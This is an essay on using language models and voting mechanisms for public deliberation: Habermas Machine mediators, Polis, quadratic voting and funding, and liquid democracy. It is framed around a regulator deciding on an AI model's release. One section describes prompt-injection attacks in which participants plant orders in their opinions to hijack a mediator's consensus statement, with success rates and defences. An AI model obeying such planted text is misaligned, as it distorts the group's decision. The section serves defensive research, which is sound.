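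These 2024 results come from a language model that was already two years old. The researchers also tried a newer and larger model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, with instructions but no special training, and found evidence that it did worse than their specially trained model. Today's models would almost certainly write better drafts, but they may not be better at predicting how Dev ranks those drafts, and the fairness of the simulated election depends on how accurate those predictions are.

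### Statements that bridge opposing camps

In Polis, an older tool, participants write short statements themselves, so it doesn't need a language model to draft them. They vote on other people's statements by choosing agree, disagree or pass. They can't reply to each other, which leaves little room for insults. Software places people who vote alike close together on a map, divides the map into groups, and shows everyone where the groups agree and disagree.

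Polis then looks for statements that appeal to every group. This is called bridging. For each group, it estimates the chance that a member agrees with the statement as

(agree votes + 1) / (all votes + 2),

and then multiplies the estimates for all the groups together. The added numbers stop a statement from getting a perfect score after two lucky votes. Suppose 1,000 people vote on the regulator's question, and they fall into a cautious group of 600 and a permissive group of 400:

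| Statement | Cautious group | Permissive group | Everyone | Bridging score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody should get the model until hospitals have repaired their systems | 95% | 10% | 61% | 0.10 |
| The developer must publish its hacking tests before any release | 60% | 55% | 58% | 0.33 |

The first statement is slightly more popular overall, but the second scores more than three times as high. Community Notes, which adds corrections to posts on the social network X, similarly publishes a note only if people who usually disagree with each other find it helpful.

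The statements that score highest under bridging will often avoid the main dispute. In the example, the regulator learns that both groups want to see the tests, which is useful but doesn't settle whether to release the model. Multiplying the estimates also gives small groups a good deal of power, so a fairly small number of fake accounts that vote like members of a small group can give a statement a low score.

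Polis has been used more in practice than the Habermas Machine. Taiwan used it in 2015 to help work out rules for Uber, and Anthropic has used it to collect public suggestions for how its chatbot should behave. The United Nations has used Remesh, a similar system, in its peacebuilding work.

### Several statements instead of one

A single statement may be the wrong goal for a divided group. In *Generative Social Choice*, Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023) instead used a language model to produce a short list of statements, each representing a fair share of the participants. The statements may contradict each other.

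Suppose 100 people write to the regulator, which wants five statements, so each statement should represent 20 people. A language model predicts how well a given statement would express a given person's view. It also writes the statement that would best suit some group of 20 among the people who don't yet have one, judged by how satisfied the group's least satisfied member would be. The 20 people whom the statement suits best are assigned to it and leave the pool, and the process repeats with the remaining 80, then 60, and so on.

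Fish and colleagues proved that this list has a property they call balanced justified representation. With *n* people and *k* statements, each statement represents *n*/*k* people, and there is never a group of at least *n*/*k* people who

- would all rate some other statement at θ or higher, and
- all rate the statement assigned to them below θ,

whatever level θ stands for.

Suppose there were such a group, and take the first of its members to leave the pool. At that moment the whole group was still there, so there was a statement that at least *n*/*k* people in the pool would rate at θ or higher. The language model's task was to write the best such statement, so everyone assigned to the one it wrote must rate it at θ or higher. That includes the departing member, which contradicts the assumption.

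This guarantee is unusual because it covers every statement anyone could have written, not just those that participants submitted. But if 20 people would all like a statement that the model should go either to everybody or to nobody, the guarantee ensures only that at least one of them gets a statement they like that much. The other 19 are too few to qualify for the guarantee on their own.

The proof also assumes that the language model does both tasks perfectly. In a sequel, also called *Generative Social Choice*, Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025) proved that the guarantee weakens gradually as the model makes bigger mistakes. They also replaced the fixed number of statements with a limit on total length. If nine people hold one view and one person holds the opposite, their rule gives the nine people nine tenths of the words, whereas two statements of equal length would misleadingly suggest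 an even split.

Fish and colleagues collected the views of 100 Americans on abortion policy, condensed them into five statements, and matched each of 100 new people to one of the statements. Of these people, 84 said that their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", and only one felt less than well represented. A later pilot with hundreds of people produced five statements on how far chatbots should adapt to their users. Boehmer and colleagues tested their version on four datasets of drug reviews and comments from a Polis discussion, and it beat four simpler methods on all of them.

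A list like this would probably help the regulator with the release decision more than a single compromise would, at least early on. It would show that one group fears an attack on hospitals and another fears a privileged few, which are problems with different solutions. Somebody would still have to vote on the decision.

### Use in 2025 and 2026

Most of the newer public uses are modest. On July 15, 2025, the government of Washington, D.C. used Stanford's DELiberationIO platform in a public session about how the city should use AI. The city's technology office said the main conclusion was that people want AI to make it easier to deal with the government (The Stanford Daily, *HAI’s Digital Economy Lab launches deliberation platform in DC*, 2025). This is close to what a technology office would hope to hear, so it is little evidence of whether the platform can produce conclusions that officials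 don't welcome.

*Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) describes a harder case, a dialogue about peace between Israelis and Palestinians. Language models cut the time needed from months to hours, and 84% to 96% of participants agreed with statements such as a call for an immediate ceasefire and the release of hostages.

Public opinion may be an obstacle. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) reports a survey that asked 1,850 Germans how useful AI would be for various tasks in a deliberation. Their answers were less encouraging than the results of the British experiments, but they were judging the idea of an AI mediator without seeing anything one had written.

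People who use the Habermas Machine or Polis need to read, write and come back as the discussion develops. *Habermolt* (2026) describes a project that tries to reduce this work by having AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf, which raises other problems.

Simulated participants would also be a convenient way for organisers to rehearse a process, but they may agree more readily than real ones. In *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, Shao (2026) recreated 100 groups of people who had discussed a well-known logic puzzle, using AI agents that started from the same answers as the human members. In like-for-like comparisons, the AI groups reached full agreement more often, by 34 to 44 percentage points, and their agreement was no sign that they had found the right answer. If the regulator tested a mediator on simulated panels,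 it would probably conclude that the mediator works much better than it does.

### Is this deliberation?

Many political theorists think the Habermas Machine leaves out the most important part of deliberation. Henrik Skaug Sætra, who studies the ethics of technology, argues in BLOG@CACM's *Computation and Deliberation* that people who sit alone and exchange texts with a machine aren't deliberating at all. In a real discussion, they would have to face someone who disagrees, and they would learn from the friction what that person values. Tessler and colleagues measured agreement and endorsement, but not whether participants came to trust or respect each other more, so Sætra thinks the system might produce only an illusion of consensus.

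Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, adds that the design reduces people to producing opinions and rating texts, while the machine combines the opinions. The name is also somewhat ironic. The philosopher Volpe, whose argument appears in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), argues that Habermas never said deliberation should be organised around reaching consensus.

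The underlying worry is about why people agree. In Habermas's ideal discussion, people change their minds because someone gives them a better reason. The Habermas Machine picks the text it predicts people will endorse most, which might contain the best reasons but might also just be vague. Everyone on the regulator's panel could endorse "release with appropriate safeguards" because Ana would take it to mean release next year and Ella would take it to mean release next week.

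Tessler and colleagues anticipated some of these objections. They accept that participants miss out on body language and the chance to build relationships. But writing privately prevents confident speakers from dominating and makes it easier to voice an unpopular opinion. They also point out that a group statement can record what the group still disagrees about, and that members may endorse it because they think it sums up the discussion fairly. They want the system to be one part of a larger process, with carefully chosen participants.

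The experiments don't settle whether people who accept these statements understand the objections to them. Supporters can point out that groups converged after reading the statements but not after only reading each other's opinions. A critic could use the same result to argue the opposite, because the people who didn't converge had seen everyone's reasons in the original words, while those who did had seen a polished compromise. One test would be to ask participants afterwards to explain the other side's best argument. If they can't, they have probably accepted the wording without understanding the objections.

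AI can also help people who do meet. *Understanding what citizens think about Antimicrobial Resistance* describes deliberative polls on drug-resistant infections, held in six middle-income countries, in which software ran video discussions among groups of 8 to 10 people. The software managed the queue of speakers, encouraged quiet members to talk and stepped in when people were rude. The groups then put questions to experts in sessions that a human chaired. Enríquez and colleagues favour this kind of supporting role, and think that language models should have no direct role in formal decisions.

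The regulator could do both by having members talk face to face for a weekend and then use a mediator to draft the recommendation. At the drafting stage, tired people tend to accept whatever the most persistent member has written. To guard against vagueness, the regulator should require every draft to name one of the three options and specify what would have to happen before access widens.

### What AI summaries leave out

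A mediator that condenses thousands of opinions will drop most of what people wrote, and it may drop some people's views more than others'. For *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025), researchers asked 300 Americans for their opinions on each of ten questions and had 18 language models summarise the answers. The summaries tended to under-represent minority positions. The order in which a model received the opinions also affected the result.

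Summaries of parliamentary debates have similar problems. Language models make less use of material in the middle of a long text, so a speaker's chance of appearing in the summary depends partly on when they spoke. *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (2025) also found differences between parties, which came mainly from leaving speakers out and less from misrepresenting them. This bias is hard to spot because every sentence in a summary can be accurate even when a whole party is missing.

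Summarising in stages reduced the effect of position. The regulator could have the system summarise small batches of opinions and then combine the summaries, which would also let people check how it had treated their own batch. An easy way to detect the problem is to shuffle the opinions and run the system several times. Nobody should rely on a summary that changes when only the order of the opinions has changed.

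### Steering by the owner

Accidental bias in the mediator is easier to deal with than interference by an owner who cares about the outcome. If the regulator rents the mediator from the company that wants to release the model, the company could interfere at two points that participants never see.

The company could influence which candidate statements the language model writes. The Schulze method compares statements fairly, but it can choose only from those it is given. In the example, B wins, but if the model never writes B, A beats C by three to two. If the model writes only versions of C, C wins. The company could also distort the predicted rankings, so that good drafts of A lose the simulated election and never reach the members.

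Tessler and colleagues compared how often their system's statements leaned towards one side with how far people's views moved that way, and found no significant relationship. This is reassuring about accidental bias in a system whose makers were trying to be fair, but it is little evidence about a system whose owner is trying to steer opinion. Sætra points out that participants may also be less suspicious of a machine, since they rated its statements as less biased than the human ones.

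As with the panel's chatbot, the obvious defence is to use a supplier with no stake in the decision, but this may be difficult because so few companies make the best models. The regulator could instead choose a model with public weights and run it on its own computers. It could also publish every candidate statement with its predicted rankings, or run the same opinions through two or three systems from different companies and compare the results. Perhaps the simplest protection is to let members add their own statements to the ones they rank in step 5. If Chloe can write B herself, the owner gains much less by leaving it out.

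### Participants who give the mediator orders

Participants can also attack the mediator by prompt injection, without any special access. The attack works because a language model receives both its instructions and the participants' opinions as text and can't reliably distinguish between them.

The third chapter of Gudiño-Rosero's dissertation, written at Toulouse, measures how well such attacks work, using opinions that people wrote for the Habermas Machine experiments. Seven fairly small language models each wrote consensus statements from these opinions, then did so again after Gudiño-Rosero replaced one opinion in each group with an attack. Some attacks gave direct orders or insisted that no agreement was possible. Others used emotional appeals, invented experts or false statistics.

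A separate program classified each statement as agreeing with the proposal, disagreeing with it or ambiguous. An attack counted as successful if it changed the classification. The test covered 62 policy questions and 35,521 pairs of statements. It included only cases in which the model had correctly reflected the majority before the attack.

Groups without a clear majority were the most vulnerable. Attacks in favour of a proposal turned 79% of ambiguous statements into agreement, compared with 58% of statements that had opposed it. Attacks against a proposal turned 49% of ambiguous statements and 35% of favourable ones into disagreement. This is a problem for the regulator, which is most likely to want a mediator when its panel is evenly split.

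Attacks that gave orders or claimed that agreement was impossible worked better than those that used emotional appeals or false evidence. The models were apparently more vulnerable to confusion about whose instructions to follow than to persuasion. In nearly all the models, attacks that favoured the positions of right-wing unionist parties succeeded more often than those that favoured left-wing parties supporting independence for parts of the UK.

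Gudiño-Rosero then added three defences, one after another, to one of the models, LLaMA 3.1 8B:

| Defences in place | Statements that went wrong |
|---|---|
| None | 57.9% |
| A detector deletes suspected attacks | 47.7% |
| The system also reduces each opinion to a stance and a list of reasons | 41.6% |
| Training also teaches the model to count the stances before it writes | 20.2% |

The detector caught over 99% of the attacks and deleted no genuine opinions, but the failure rate fell by only about ten percentage points, so missed attacks can't explain most of the remaining failures. More likely, a model this small is bad at working out what the majority thinks, which would also explain why teaching it to count helped the most. Giving the model a calculator instead brought the rate down to 29.6%.

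A drawback of the full set of defences is that, even without an attack, the protected model's statement fell into a different category from the unprotected model's about 15% of the time. The tests used small models and attacks written in ordinary language. Larger models may resist such attacks better, but Gudiño-Rosero acknowledges that a determined attacker would study the detector and write something it misses.

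The experiment differs in two ways from how a regulator would use a mediator. It treats a statement as correct only if it reflects the majority, whereas the Habermas Machine is supposed to find a compromise. It also leaves out the stages in which people rank and criticise the drafts. In those stages, Ana, Ben and Chloe would presumably notice a statement that had been hijacked to favour general release.

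The regulator can avoid part of the problem by using ordinary software, rather than a language model, to count. If each member also ticks a box for withholding, vetted access or general release, the software can add up the answers exactly, and any statement that doesn't fit the totals is worth checking.

Checking the reasons is harder, especially in a large consultation. Five people can tell whether a statement reflects what they wrote, but when 40,000 take part, hardly anyone knows what the others said, so a vote on the final text might not reveal that the mediator had left out half of the opinions. The regulator could draw a few hundred participants by lot, show each one the system's summary of their opinion, and ask whether it is accurate.

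## Counting how strongly people care: quadratic voting and funding

Tick boxes give the regulator an exact count, but they don't record how strongly each member feels. Someone who mildly prefers general release counts as much as someone who runs a hospital and dreads it. In 1956 the political scientist Robert Dahl called this the problem of intensity. He thought that an intense minority should sometimes prevail over a nearly indifferent majority, but he saw no practical way to tell when, as Casella and Sanchez (2017) recount in *Democracy and Intensity of Preferences*. Quadratic voting is meant to measure intensity by making people pay for votes, in money or in credits, with each additional vote on the same question costing more than the last.

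### Why the price is a square

Casting *v* votes on a question costs *v*² credits.

| Votes | Total cost | Cost of the last vote |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 3 | 9 | 5 |
| 4 | 16 | 7 |

Someone who already has *v* votes pays about 2*v* credits for the next one. That vote is worth *p* × *u* credits to them, where *p* is the chance that one extra vote changes the result and *u* is the number of credits they would give up to see their side win. They should keep buying until 2*v* is about equal to *pu*, which means buying about *pu*/2 votes.

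If *p* is the same for everybody, a person who cares three times as much buys three times as many votes. Adding up the votes then gives the same winner as adding up how much everyone cares.

Say the regulator asks 100 people whether the model should go on general release, and everyone thinks an extra vote has a 1% chance of changing the result. The 60 supporters would each give up 200 credits to get their way, and the 40 opponents would each give up 600.

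| | People | Votes each | Credits each | Total votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For general release | 60 | 1 | 1 | 60 |
| Against | 40 | 3 | 9 | 120 |

An ordinary vote would approve the release by 60 to 40, but under quadratic voting the minority blocks it by 120 votes to 60. Measured in credits, blocking it is the better outcome, because winning is worth 24,000 credits in total to the opponents and 12,000 to the supporters.

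Other prices don't have this property. If every vote cost one credit, an extra vote would be worth more than its price to everyone in the example, so they would all keep buying and the side with more credits would win. Aarau's ballot charged one point per vote, and Pournaras explains that its three-project minimum was meant to stop people from putting all their points on one project. If *v* votes cost *v*³ credits, someone who cared three times as much would buy only about 1.7 times as many votes.

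### What the argument assumes

The argument assumes that a credit is worth the same to everyone, that voters act independently, and that everyone sees a similar chance of being decisive. In *Nash Equilibria for Quadratic Voting*, Lalley and Weyl (2014) analysed what happens when people vote strategically, taking each other's votes into account. They assumed two options, with each person's strength of preference drawn independently from the same distribution. Under these assumptions, the expected loss compared with the best possible decision approaches zero as the group grows.

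Lalley and Weyl also found that the third assumption is never exactly true. Most voters have nearly the same chance of being decisive, but in a lopsided contest there can be exceptions on the losing side. In a large group each typical voter buys only a tiny fraction of a vote, so the winning margin doesn't grow with the number of voters, and one person who hates the likely result enough can afford to overturn it alone. The chance that such a person exists falls roughly in inverse proportion to the size of the group. This is reassuring if voters are random members of the public, but less so if one of them owns a large part of the company that made the model.

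An attacker can also change voters' beliefs about how likely their votes are to be decisive. If chatbots persuade the 40 opponents that general release is certain to win, the opponents may save their credits and buy one vote each instead of three. General release then wins by 60 to 40, although nobody has changed their mind about the model.

### Money or equal credits

Voters in Lalley and Weyl's scheme pay in dollars. The most obvious objection is that a dollar means much less to a rich person than to a poor one, so rich people would buy more votes even if they cared no more. Charging the square of the number of votes limits this advantage but doesn't remove it. An investor who spends $1 million gets 1,000 votes, as many as 1,000 people who spend $1 each.

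In *Voting Squared* (2015), the law professor Eric Posner and Glen Weyl argue that giving proper weight to strong preferences should make politics more equitable. Casella and Sanchez are warier of having people pay for votes with money, because this ties a person's influence to their economic power.

The usual way to remove the advantage of wealth is to give everyone the same number of credits, which they can spend only on the ballot. But this changes what the votes measure. If the ballot has a single question, the credits have no other use, so everybody spends all of them and the result is an ordinary majority vote. Equal budgets work only when people can divide their credits between several questions.

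Even then, a ballot shows only how much someone cares about one question compared with the others on it. If Ana and Ella each have 100 credits for four questions and Ana cares only about the release, she casts 10 votes on it. Ella cares twice as much as Ana about the release, but she cares just as strongly about each of the other three questions. She therefore spends 25 credits on each of the four and casts only 5 votes on the release. A simple model in Casella and Sanchez's appendix gives the same result. It divides a voter's strength of feeling on each question by a measure of that strength across the whole ballot.

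Equal budgets therefore give some power to whoever writes the ballot. A developer that wanted general release could press the regulator to add three questions about hospital safety. The people most worried about hospitals would spend credits on those questions and have fewer left to oppose the release. The regulator should probably finalize the list of questions before any company knows which of its models will be on it.

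### Colorado, Taiwan and surveys

Democrats in Colorado's House of Representatives first used quadratic voting in 2019 to decide which bills should get limited funding. Previously, each member had picked 10 or 15 bills, which showed which bills were popular but not which ones mattered most to members. In the 2019 vote, 41 lawmakers each received 100 tokens to spread over 107 bills, according to Bloomberg Businessweek's *A New Way of Voting That Makes Zealotry Expensive*. A bill on equal pay for women won clearly, and nobody spent all their tokens on one bill.

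The Senate's Democrats joined in 2021, when the two caucuses had more than 80 bills and $50 million to consider, and its Republicans followed in 2022. State agencies also tried the method, and a task force on mental health and addiction used it to choose among 19 proposals. The task force strongly backed a new state agency, which the governor then endorsed. But the governor's office didn't adopt the results of some other polls, according to *Quadratic Voting in Colorado* by RadicalxChange, which promotes quadratic voting and helped run the polls. Even its account shows only that the results were clear and that officials found them useful, and nobody checked whether the legislature funded better bills.

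Taiwan uses the method in its Presidential Hackathon, a yearly contest for ideas to improve public services. Each verified participant gets 99 points. Nine votes for one team take 81 points and ten would take 100, so nobody can spend all their points on one team. In 2020 the votes improved a team's chances of advancing, alongside scores from a panel of judges, according to PDIS's *When We Wish Together We Accomplish Together* (2020). Taiwan Today reported in *Winners of Presidential Hackathon awards honored in Taipei* (2020) that more than 10,000 people took part that year. The contest still used quadratic voting in September 2026.

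Results published by the Presidential Hackathon (2024) show how differently people spread their points. That year 7,267 people voted. One proposal received 3,477 votes from 437 people, or about eight each, so on average they must have spent at least 63 of their 99 points on it. Another received 165 votes from 59 people, fewer than three each. The totals don't show whether the first group cared more or the proposal's team asked friends and relatives to give it all their points.

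Surveys provide better evidence that the method captures what people want. On a normal rating scale, a respondent can call every issue "very important", but the limited budget in a quadratic survey forces them to choose. Quarfoot and colleagues randomly assigned people to one format or the other, and Cheng and colleagues compared survey answers with what people then did when money was involved. *Fair Decisions through Plurality* (Miller, Weyl and Kanich, 2025) reports that both studies found quadratic surveys measured preferences more accurately. A regulator could use such a survey to learn which risks worry people most without making the results binding.

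### Does it lead to better decisions?

Measuring preferences well doesn't guarantee a better decision. Casella and Sanchez tested this in 2016 with 647 Californians and four possible state ballot proposals on bilingual schools, teachers' job security, reporting undocumented immigrants, and public votes on large infrastructure projects. Participants said how they would vote and divided 100 points among the proposals by importance.

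About half of them then used a simplified form of quadratic voting. They could cast four votes of weight 1, three of weight 1.2, two of weight 1.5 or one of weight 2, each on a different proposal. These weights are close to what four credits would give under the exact rule. The researchers promised $250 to an organisation supporting any proposal that passed, to give people a reason to take the vote seriously.

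All four results were the same as under majority voting. The closest was the immigration proposal, which failed by 136 to 130 in the ordinary vote and by 124.6 to 124.4 in the quadratic one.

Four results are too few to judge a voting system, so Casella and Sanchez created 10,000 simulated electorates by repeatedly drawing from the 313 usable respondents. In about 30% of them, quadratic voting let a minority win at least one proposal. They scored each system on a scale from 0% for tossing coins to 100% for always picking the side with more importance points. Quadratic voting averaged 98% and majority voting 94%, a difference that wasn't statistically significant.

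When simulated voters copied the real respondents' choices, 36% of the electorates in which a minority won something ended up worse off than under majority rule. This may be partly because people concentrated their votes too much. In theory, 24% of them should have put everything into one heavy vote, but 40% did.

The other respondents tried a simpler system called storable votes, which gave them one normal vote on each proposal and one bonus vote to use on any proposal. In simulations that combined both groups, storable votes scored 94%, against 97% for quadratic voting and 89% for majority voting. These differences weren't significant either. If the regulator expects voters to struggle with squaring, it would lose little by giving them a bonus vote instead.

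All of this concerns questions of value. Quadratic voting may do harm when people want the same thing but know different amounts about how to get it. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) reports that Benhaim and colleagues showed that the rising price of each extra vote can push better-informed voters towards abstaining, so the group does worse than it would if votes had a constant price. That is another reason not to use quadratic voting to estimate the chance of a hospital shutdown.

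### Sharing out a subsidy

Quadratic funding applies similar mathematics to projects that benefit many people, such as free software or independent safety tests of AI models. Vitalik Buterin, Zoë Hitzig and Glen Weyl proposed it as a way for a sponsor to top up small donations. If the gifts to a project are *c*₁, *c*₂ and so on, the project receives

(√*c*₁ + √*c*₂ + …)².

A hundred gifts of $1 produce $10,000, so the sponsor adds $9,900. One gift of $100 produces $100, and the sponsor adds nothing.

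Quadratic funding is this generous because people normally give too little to things they share. If an extra dollar of testing is worth two cents to each of 100 people, it is worth $2 in total, but no selfish person would pay for it alone. Under quadratic funding, when 100 people have each given $1, an extra cent from one of them adds about $1 to the project's total. Each person therefore keeps giving until an extra dollar of testing is worth only one cent to them. At that point it is worth $1 to all 100 together, and any further dollar would bring less than a dollar of benefit.

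Sponsors have limited money. Gitcoin, a crowdfunding platform that mostly supports open-source software, typically offers $50,000 to $200,000 in a funding round. It calculates each project's subsidy by the formula and then scales all the subsidies down to fit the pool. With a pool of $5,000, a project with 100 gifts of $1 would get about $4,850 and one with four gifts of $25 would get about $150, although both raised $100 from donors. Most rounds also limit the share of the pool that one project can take.

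### Splitting accounts and pooling votes

Both systems reward a person for posing as several people. With 100 credits in one account, a voter can buy 10 votes. If they split the credits evenly across four accounts, they can buy 5 votes with each, for a total of 20. In quadratic funding, a donor who splits $100 evenly across 100 fake accounts turns it into $10,000.

Charging for accounts reduces the advantage of opening many of them but doesn't remove it. If an account costs one credit, someone with 100 credits does best by opening 50 accounts and putting one credit in each, which gives 50 votes. Raising the fee to four credits only halves this to about 25. *Concave is the New Linear* (Bennett, Vander Vos and colleagues, 2026) proves that under any fixed fee per account, an attacker's votes grow at least in proportion to their money, which squaring the cost of votes was supposed to prevent.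 The paper estimates that with quadratic voting and no identity checks, an attacker could capture a $300 million vote at Uniswap, an organisation run by votes of token holders, for about $75,000.

If everyone gets the same budget, an attacker gains nothing by splitting credits among fake people unless they can also get extra budgets. Each fake person then adds 100 credits, so fake people do about as much damage as in an ordinary election. Either way, quadratic voting depends on checking identities.

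Identity checks don't stop real people from working together. One voter who wants 20 votes must spend 400 credits. If a friend who doesn't care about the question agrees to help, each can buy 10 votes for 100 credits, so together they get 20 votes for 200.

People who care about different things can also trade votes. If Ana cares only about the release and Ben only about prices, each can spend 100 credits to cast 10 votes on their own question. If both instead spend 50 credits on each question, each casts about 7 votes per question, giving both questions about 14 votes for the side they want. Finding such partners used to take time and trust, but an AI assistant that knew the priorities of thousands of users could arrange these trades in minutes.

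Bribery can be cheap as well. In the earlier vote, general release lost 60 to 120. If each voter has 100 credits, the developer needs to pay only 7 of the 60 supporters to spend their whole budget on this question. They then cast 70 votes instead of 7, and general release wins 123 to 120. To reverse the 60 to 40 result under majority voting, somebody would have to bribe 11 people to change sides.

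Research on bribery and collusion is mixed. Tamai and Kasahara found in numerical examples that quadratic voting is less resistant to bribery than one vote per token, according to *Toward Web 4.0*. Austgen and colleagues, in *Voting-Bloc Entropy* (2025), showed that quadratic voting can favour a briber because it gives small token holders more influence, although people who take the vote seriously may then demand larger bribes. Weyl found in 2017 that quadratic voting is somewhat robust to certain kinds of collusion and fraud, as *Fixed-budget and Multiple-issue Quadratic Voting* (2024) notes.

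### Discounts for people who act together

Donors can distort quadratic funding without cheating. Miller and colleagues proved that it overspends if people care about each other as well as themselves. For example, one project might benefit two people and another only one person, who has hundreds of loyal friends. If the friends all donate, the second project takes nearly the whole pool. Something similar happened at Gitcoin, where six of the eight volunteer organisers whom Miller and colleagues interviewed said the formula gave too much to the most popular projects, and many called it a popularity contest.

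Their solution, which they call Connection-Oriented Quadratic Funding, gives less extra money for support from people who belong to the same group. The ordinary subsidy comes from pairs of donors. Each pair adds twice the square root of the product of their gifts, so two gifts of $1 add $2. The new formula uses pairs of groups, and for each pair it counts only gifts from people who belong to one group but not the other. For 100 gifts of $1, and before any scaling, the subsidy changes like this:

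| Donors' groups (no overlaps) | Subsidy |
|---|---|
| One group of 100 | $0 |
| Two groups of 50 | $100 |
| Ten groups of 10 | $900 |
| 100 groups of one | $9,900 |

Gitcoin knew little about its donors, so it grouped them by the projects they supported. Between late 2023 and 2025, organisers chose the new formula, alone or blended with the old one, for 32 of 38 rounds, which gave away about $4 million. All eight interviewees thought it distributed money better. That is encouraging, but the sample was small and the researchers were assessing their own design.

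The discount also penalises honest agreement. One organiser complained that donors who independently noticed the same good projects counted for less. Half of the interviewees worried that people would have less reason to take part, because recruiting supporters brought in less money. Cheats can adapt by having each fake donor support a different mix of other projects, so that the donors look unrelated. AI agents could do this easily, although the extra donations would cost money.

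I expect the discount to cause a deeper problem in a vote on releasing a model, because quadratic voting is meant to protect minorities who feel strongly.

Forty patients with the same rare disease may agree because a new drug matters to all of them, and a formula that treats them as one bloc would give too little weight to people who should be heard. Somebody also has to define the groups. The regulator could reasonably discount votes from the developer's employees, but it should publish that rule before anyone votes.

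### Ballots that nobody can sell

A secret ballot hinders vote trading as well as bribery. If Ben can't prove how he voted, Ana can't tell whether he kept his side of the deal, and he would do better to spend all 100 credits on prices.

Votes are harder to keep secret online than in a polling booth, because a voter can show a vote buyer their screen. One remedy is to let people change their votes until the poll closes, so that a screenshot proves little. Taiwan's Presidential Hackathon allows this, according to its voting manual, *民眾票選操作說明手冊* (2026). A determined buyer could still watch people vote in the last few minutes or demand their passwords.

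Stronger systems encrypt votes and let each voter secretly replace the key used to authorise their votes, which invalidates any vote cast with the old key. The organiser publishes a mathematical proof that the total is correct without revealing individual ballots. In the common versions, though, the organiser can still read the votes, so everyone has to trust it not to help someone buy other people's votes. These systems are also hard to explain to people who lose. If voters pay with real money, their bank records may reveal how many votes they bought.

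Secrecy creates a different problem when the voters are elected representatives. In Colorado, RadicalxChange emailed each lawmaker a private link for ranking bills, reported only the totals and deleted the individual ballots. A campaign group sued, and in January 2024 the Denver District Court ruled that this secrecy broke the state's open meetings law. Its *Order re: Determination of Questions of Law* (2024) called quadratic voting itself useful and lawful, but held that the public had a right to see how representatives ranked bills, partly because the rankings could reveal deals between lawmakers.

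Bob Marshall, one of the lawmakers named in the lawsuit, said the method would be fine if members disclosed their votes (Franz 2024, *Transparency advocates react to judge's ruling halting secret ballot system*). Democrats replaced it that April with another process (Goodland, *The votes are in and here's what Colorado lawmakers want to spend*). Citizens on the regulator's panel answer to no voters, so the case for keeping their votes secret is much stronger.

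Even a perfectly secret ballot can't stop a bribe that depends only on the result. The developer could promise everyone in the country a free year of the model if general release wins. It wouldn't need to know how anybody voted, and it could present the offer as a launch promotion.

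## Letting people pass their vote to someone they trust

Under quadratic voting, voters need an opinion on every question and a sense of how much each one matters to them, but few people will read a frontier model's test results to form an opinion. Liquid democracy lets each person vote directly or pass the vote to a delegate, who can pass it on again. Some of the ideas behind it date back to an 1884 work by Charles Dodgson, better known as Lewis Carroll, according to *Liquid Democracy with Ranked Delegations* (2021).

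### Where a vote ends up

An elected representative normally deals with every subject for several years. In liquid democracy, people can choose different delegates for different topics and can switch delegates or take their vote back at any time. *Delegations as Adaptive Representation Patterns* (2025) lists these among the basic components of the system, along with chains of delegation. If Ana delegates to Ben and Ben delegates to Chloe, Chloe casts three votes.

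A chain can also lead nowhere, because it loops back on itself or because the last delegate doesn't vote. In *Resilient Liquid Democracy*, Li and Pournaras (2026) deal with both problems by letting people rank several delegates and add a backup ballot. Suppose the regulator puts the release decision to a public vote under their rules, and seven people submit the following:

| Place on voter list | Delegates, in order | Own ballot | Where the vote goes |
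|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Ana | Ben | None | Vetted access, through Ben and Chloe |
| 2. Ben | Chloe | None | Vetted access, through Chloe |
| 3. Chloe | None | Vetted access | Vetted access |
| 4. Dev | Ella, then Chloe | None | Vetted access, through Chloe |
| 5. Ella | Dev | General release | Vetted access, through Dev and Chloe |
| 6. Finn | Grace | Withhold | Withhold, because Grace didn't vote |
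| 7. Grace | None | None | Nowhere |

Dev and Ella delegated to each other. The software breaks the loop by moving whoever comes first on the voter list to their next choice, so Dev's vote goes to Chloe and Ella's follows, giving Chloe five votes. If Ella had come before Dev, her own ballot would have counted because she had no other delegate. Dev's vote would have followed hers, and general release would have had two votes instead of none. The regulator should publish its rule for loops before anyone votes.

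Voters who choose delegates by topic can end up with contradictory votes, a problem Christoff and Grossi (2016) analysed in *Liquid Democracy*. Ana might use three delegates for three linked questions: whether hospitals are ready, whether the model should go on general release if they are, and whether it should go on general release. If the delegates vote yes, yes and no, each may have a consistent view, but Ana's three votes contradict each other. Having one delegate cover all the linked questions is safer.

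The right to take a vote back is useful only to people who know how their delegate plans to vote. The regulator could ask anyone who holds many votes to announce their choice a few days before voting closes.

### Fewer voters who know more

Suppose the panel faces a question with a correct answer, such as whether most hospitals will have repaired their systems by June. Its fifteen members judge independently, and each is right 60% of the time. They can pass their votes to outside specialists, who have no votes of their own and are each right 70% of the time.

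| Who casts the 15 votes | Chance that the majority is right |
|---|---|
| The 15 members | 79% |
| One specialist | 70% |
| Three specialists with 5 votes each | 78% |
| Five specialists with 3 votes each | 84% |
| Fifteen specialists with 1 vote each | 95% |

A single specialist knows more than any member but does worse than all of them together, because independent mistakes tend to cancel out. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet showed that when independent voters are each right more than half the time, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows. A majority of the 101 members is right about 98% of the time, while one specialist is right 70% of the time, however many people delegate to them. Five specialists may be little better than one if they all rely on the same test report from the developer, because their mistakes would not be independent.

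A member who knows one specialist can't tell whether the other 14 know different specialists or are about to choose the same one. Delegating raises the group's chance of being right to 95% in one case and lowers it to 70% in the other. In another paper called *Liquid Democracy*, Kahng, Mackenzie and Procaccia (2018) proved that this difficulty is general. They studied local rules, which tell each person whether and to whom to delegate using only information about that person's own contacts, and they assumed that people delegate only to someone better informed. They wanted a rule with two properties:

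- **Positive gain:** in some groups, delegation makes the correct answer more likely than direct voting does.
- **Do no harm:** however small a loss one is prepared to accept, delegation never costs more than that once the group is large enough.

No local rule has both.

A rule that uses information about the whole network can achieve both, for instance by capping the number of votes that reach any one person. The proof requires the cap to grow more slowly than the square root of the logarithm of the number of voters. That value is 2.6 for a thousand voters and 3.7 for a million, so the cap barely rises as the number of voters increases.

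### When delegation helps

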